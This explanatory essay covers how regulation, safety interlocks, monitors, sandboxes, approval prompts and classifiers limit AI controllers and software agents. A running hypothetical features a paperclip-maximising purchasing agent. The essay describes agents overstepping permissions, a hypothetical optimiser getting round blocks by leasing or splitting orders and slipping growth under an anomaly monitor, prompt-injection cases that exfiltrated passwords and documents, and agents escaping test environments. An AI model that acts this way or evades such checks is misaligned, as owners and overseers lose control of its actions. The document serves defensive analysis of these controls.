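From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who sell machines in Europe will have to follow the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. Under the regulation, the control system of an autonomous machine with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", such as one that keeps learning, must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".

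Related requirements cover control systems. It must be possible to correct a self-evolving machine at any time to keep it safe. No machine may change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazardous situation. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping after someone gives a stop command. If a self-evolving machine relies on software for a safety function, its control system must also be able to record data about safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

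For a single machine, the phrase "defined task and movement space" sets a legal limit on the action space, but how much it rules out depends on how broadly the manufacturer defines the task. If an assembly robot's task is to bolt together the parts in front of it, it can assemble a new wire-bending machine without leaving its task or movement space. The requirement applies to machines' control systems, so it wouldn't cover purchasing software that orders a machine from a catalogue.

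The new machine would still have to meet the Regulation's requirements. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer, so the paperclip factory's owners would have to assess the risks of an eleventh machine before using it. If it worked with the other ten as a single system, they would have to consider the risks of the whole group. But the European Union defines a hazard as a potential source of "injury or damage to health", so the owners would have to check for dangers such as a crushed hand without having to consider whether the factory needed the machine.

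The European Union's rules on AI in machinery are still changing. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect in July 2026. It moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the EU's general AI law, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write these requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

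Security agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have also issued voluntary guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power stations and waterworks. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the equipment and software that control physical processes. It advises companies to limit AI's active control of this equipment unless a human is involved, because problems can get worse before an operator notices them. Where AI only needs data, the plant should send it out without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. Companies should also be able to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control.

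CISA and its partners are especially wary of large language models, which can produce plausible but false information. They write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

Keeping humans involved conflicts with one of the main reasons for buying an AI controller. Yokogawa listed a significant drop in manual interventions among the benefits at Fadhili, and Google automated its cooling because people found carrying out the AI's recommendations too much work. CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills they would need to run the plant without it. Operators get less practice as the controller performs better, so human oversight may weaken as the plant comes to depend more on the AI.

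### Growth that sets off no alarm

CISA specifies that "safety" in its guidance always means physical safety. The interlocks and safety systems likewise protect people, the surroundings and the equipment from physical harm. Their designers did not intend them to detect a plant that is growing steadily through authorised orders.

Suppose the optimiser in charge of the distillation column can also buy equipment, and it orders a second column just like the first. The new column comes with the same valve limits, the same interlock and its own safety system. Each of these devices checks conditions inside a single column, so none of them would stop the optimiser from adding a second column, or a tenth, as long as conditions inside each one were normal.

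A safety review would probably come closest to catching the expansion. IEC 61511 requires companies to assess the safety effects before making a change that could affect a safety system. American rules for highly hazardous chemicals require a similar procedure, except when a company replaces a part with an equivalent one. Reviewers of a tenth column would ask whether the site had enough cooling water and whether a fire could spread from one column to the next. If the answers were satisfactory, they would have no safety reason to object.

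Slow growth can also escape automatic monitoring. CISA expects that, as companies gain experience, they can move from fixed thresholds towards detecting anomalies, or departures from normal behaviour. Whether this catches slow growth depends on how the monitor defines normal. Suppose it raises an alarm when a week's steam use is more than 5 per cent above the average of the previous four weeks. If the plant grows by 1 per cent a week, its steam use is always about 2.5 per cent above that average, so the alarm never sounds. After two years, the plant uses 2.8 times as much steam as at the start. A fixed limit of 20 per cent above the original level would have raised an alarm after 19 weeks.

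The owners could use existing control equipment to limit capacity directly, for instance by programming a PLC to send start signals to at most ten wire-bending machines. This would work only if the optimiser couldn't reprogram the PLC or have somebody wire a new machine to bypass it. The owners would also have to decide on a maximum in advance, which safety engineers have no reason to do for them.

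The AI systems most likely to be able to order machinery work far from the interlocks. Engineers commonly divide a plant's systems into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0, through controllers and control rooms, to business networks at levels 4 and 5. According to CISA, companies typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where AI agents may also help improve business processes. Purchasing normally happens at those upper levels. An AI purchasing agent is limited by its software account's permissions and by whoever approves the budget, and a steam valve's interlock has no effect on it.

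Some physical limits restrict growth by accident. If the paperclip factory's machines each draw 4 kilowatts and its electricity connection can supply 50, running a thirteenth machine will overload it. A controller that could write to the electricity company might apply for a larger connection, and the company's engineers would check whether the cables could carry the load.

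## How software agents are sandboxed and restricted

A plant controller chooses among a few valve positions, whereas a general-purpose software agent often has a command line, the text window through which programmers control a computer. The agent can use it to run programs it has written itself. Nobody can list everything such an agent might do, so developers instead restrict which files it can open, which computers it can contact and which accounts it can use. The best-documented examples are coding agents, which write and test software, because the companies that sell them publish a good deal about these restrictions.

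Most of the methods have older counterparts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished giving a superintelligent system safe goals from limiting what it can do, which he called *capability control*, and described four classes of capability control. Boxing, now a common product feature, confines the system physically or restricts the information that passes in and out. Incentive methods put it in a situation where cooperating serves its own goals. Stunting weakens it, for instance with slow hardware or little data, and tripwires shut it down at signs of dangerous activity. He thought capability control could at best be a temporary aid while people learned to give such systems safe goals.

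### What a sandbox removes

A *sandbox* is a computing environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent can change files only in the folder where it is working, and can connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces both limits, so they also apply to any program the agent writes or starts.

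A sandbox has to limit both network access and file access. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any passwords it found, and one that could change any file could easily escape the sandbox and reach the network. Within these limits, the agent can work without asking about every step. Anthropic's staff saw 84 per cent fewer permission requests once they used the sandbox.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has similar defaults. According to *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with no network access and can't write outside the project folder. Within that folder, it can't change the subfolder that holds its own configuration. When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, a setup phase uses the network and any passwords it needs to install software. The system then removes the passwords, and by default the agent works offline.

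If a job needs the internet, the user can supply a list of permitted sites. When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, the company permits some sites, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, 2026). It restricts commands in a similar way. Codex can view a proposed code change without asking, for example, while other commands need approval or are blocked. Administrators set some of these limits, which employees can't override.

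The lists apply *least privilege*, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task requires. When a task needs an exception, OpenAI suggests a narrow rule for that command rather than broader access. Agents don't always follow this principle when they set permissions themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. An automatic check blocked the attempt.

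How much isolation an agent needs depends partly on who is watching it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* compares three designs. Claude's chat service runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code works directly on a programmer's computer, since a programmer can usually judge the commands it proposes. Claude Cowork, a product for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which can access only the folders the user has chosen. Anthropic wanted a fixed boundary there because most office workers can't tell whether a line of code is safe.

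Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. The virtual machine that confined Cowork kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers, so their security teams couldn't watch the agent at work. Administrators can retrieve its logs afterwards, which helps somewhat, but by then the supplier would already have any order the agent had placed.

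### Asking a person first

Agents must still be able to take some consequential steps, and the usual safeguard is to require a person's approval. Codex needs approval to edit files outside the project folder or use the network. It also needs approval to use any outside tool labelled "destructive", but this rule offers no protection if the tool's maker left the label off.

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests they see. Most requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's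 classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a programmer with real data at stake would probably do better than 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. Still, the decline over a session seems likely to occur in real work too, and a purchasing manager who approves dozens of orders a day is in a similar position to the testers.

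People examine larger decisions more closely. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Many of those rejections must be ordinary disagreements about how to write the software, but someone who reads a whole plan is likely to notice that it includes a new machine. In the paperclip factory, reviewing the plan once was also far less burdensome than approving machines one at a time.

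A classifier doesn't get tired, but it misses some actions it should block, and an agent can try another route after a refusal. Claude usually responds to a block by finding a safer way to proceed or asking the user. An optimiser that counted only paperclips might instead lease a machine it had been blocked from buying. If it tried three routes, and the classifier had an independent 11 per cent chance of missing each one, at least one would get through about 30 per cent of the time. Claude Code limits such attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to working systems.

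Judging an action by what the user wants can also fail when the user's own instructions are harmful. In an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions, one of which was to send the employee's cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the attack. The same problem can arise in the paperclip factory without any deception, because the owners have told the agent to make as many clips as possible and an order for a larger machine fits that instruction.

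### An agent that buys for the factory

Suppose the owners let an agent of this kind do their purchasing. It reads stock levels, browses suppliers' websites, places orders and pays from a company account. Its objective is still the number of clips made over many months. Wire costs $3 per thousand clips, so ten machines running constantly use $21,600 worth in a 30-day month. A small machine costs $2,000. One with ten times the capacity costs about $8,000 by the six-tenths rule, and the agent has found one for sale.

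| Restriction | Does it stop the $8,000 order? | Legitimate work it also stops |
|---|---|---|
| No network access | Yes | All online purchasing |
| Access to purchasing files only | No | Checking repair records to see which parts are wearing out |
| List of permitted sites | Only if no permitted supplier sells machines | Finding a cheaper supplier, or a new one in an emergency |
| List of permitted items | Yes | Ordering an unusual bearing after a breakdown |
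| Limit of $6,000 per order | Yes, unless the agent can split the payment | Buying two weeks' wire at a bulk discount |
| Limit of $25,000 a month on all spending | No, but it removes the reason for the order | Keeping ten machines supplied if wire gets much dearer |
| Limit on computing time | No | Comparing hundreds of offers |
| Approval for all equipment | Yes, if the manager refuses | Replacing a broken machine overnight |

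Cutting off network access is the strongest of these measures, but it is the least useful for a purchasing agent, which has to reach suppliers. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends allowing outbound traffic only to approved addresses, which for this agent would mean a list of suppliers. But if an approved wire merchant also sells machinery, the list would not stop the agent from ordering machinery on the merchant's website.

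Anthropic ran into this problem with Cowork. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service, so that address was on its list of permitted addresses. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could get Claude to upload a user's documents to somebody else's account on the same service. The check covered only the destination, which was permitted. Anthropic now thinks of each entry on such a list as a "capability grant", which allows everything the site can do. It fixed the fault by also checking that each request carried the credentials issued for that session. In a factory, the equivalent would be a program outside the agent's control that reads every order and passes only listed items.

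A spending limit of $6,000 per order allows a week's wire, at $5,040, and blocks the large machine. It doesn't block four small machines bought in four separate orders, or a lease at $400 a month. To close the gap for leases, the owners would have to count a contract's full value against the limit on the day the agent signs it.

The monthly limit restricts how much machinery is worth buying, as well as the price of a single machine. With $25,000 for all its spending, the factory can never buy wire for more than about 8.3 million clips a month, and twelve small machines can already make that many. The agent would gain from adding two small machines, but the large one would cost twice as much as the pair and leave most of its capacity idle. This works only because the limit covers wire as well. If the owners paid for wire from a separate account without a limit, the agent could spend the entire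 $25,000 on machinery and still have plenty of wire to run it. But the limit leaves the factory no margin. If the price of wire rose by a fifth, even the original ten machines would stand idle for about a day each month.

Developers can restrict an agent's running time, its number of steps or the number of copies it can start. Any of these limits would hamper a system that tried to use a huge computer to recheck its clip count, but they would do little to stop an agent from ordering more machinery. Ordering a machine takes a few page visits and a form, so a limit tight enough to prevent it would prevent nearly all purchasing.

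Replacement orders are the hardest to classify because they look just like orders for growth. The owners could allow a purchase only when an old machine leaves the inventory. That would keep the number of machines at ten, but the agent could still replace each small machine with one ten times as large. To prevent this, the owners would have to compare the rated capacities of the old and new machines, and someone would have to check the ratings.

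### Removing abilities from the model

All these measures limit what the agent can reach without making it less capable. A developer can also try to make a model worse at something, which is close to what Bostrom called stunting. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and run it on their own computers, so Moonshot couldn't rely on a sandbox of its own.

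*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. The skill came partly from security material in the general training data and partly from security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. The company removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. In an in-house test of turning recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks, the uncut version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 per cent. The older Kimi K3 solved only 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

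Developers rarely publish such comparisons, which makes this one valuable. Removing the material roughly doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but most of the skill survived. Britain's AI Security Institute later tested the released model on simulated networks, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched a closed one that Anthropic had released in June. Writing attacks draws on the same understanding of code as writing software, so general coding practice probably taught the model much of what the removed material would have.

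Purchasing would be harder still to separate, because an agent buys a machine the same way it buys wire, by reading a catalogue, comparing prices and filling in a form. Developers could remove texts about machine tools from its training, but it would then be worse at choosing spare parts and could still read the supplier's product pages. Removing abilities seems more promising where the dangerous skill has little in common with the useful one. It also has an advantage over a sandbox, because the person running the model can't simply switch it off, although someone with the weights could restore the missing abilities through further training.

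### Sandboxes as built and in principle

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that both companies have disclosed that some of their agents got out of test environments and reached other systems, and that the European Commission could open investigations as early as December 2026. These cases show that some sandboxes used at leading laboratories allowed more than their designers intended. Estimating how often sandboxes fail would also require a count of the sessions in which they held.

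The objection that designers choose the available actions still holds in principle. But an agent can take any action the software permits, including those its builders overlooked and may discover only when an agent uses them. A sandbox for a general-purpose agent contains a lot of code, any of which may have faults.

Across its products, Anthropic found that standard sandboxing components, such as the software that runs virtual machines, held up, while the parts it had written itself failed. Attackers had been testing the standard components for years. This suggests that sandboxes can improve, though the evidence is one company's account of its own products. The software developer Willison (2026) complains that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, and praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

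A sandbox's past reliability is weaker evidence when agents are improving, so a barrier that held against older agents still needs testing against newer ones. Anthropic writes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Moonshot's test included flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system on which many sandboxes depend. The models in that test had the source code and a hint, which made the task easier than finding an unknown flaw from inside a sandbox.

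Better engineering can't remove the need for some opening in the sandbox. An agent that can't affect anything outside its sandbox can't order wire, and any channel that carries orders for wire may carry other orders too. In two of the incidents Anthropic learned the most from, the employee's passwords and the user's documents each left by a path the company had permitted. A purchasing agent in a flawless sandbox could get its larger machine the same way, through an account that accepts the order.
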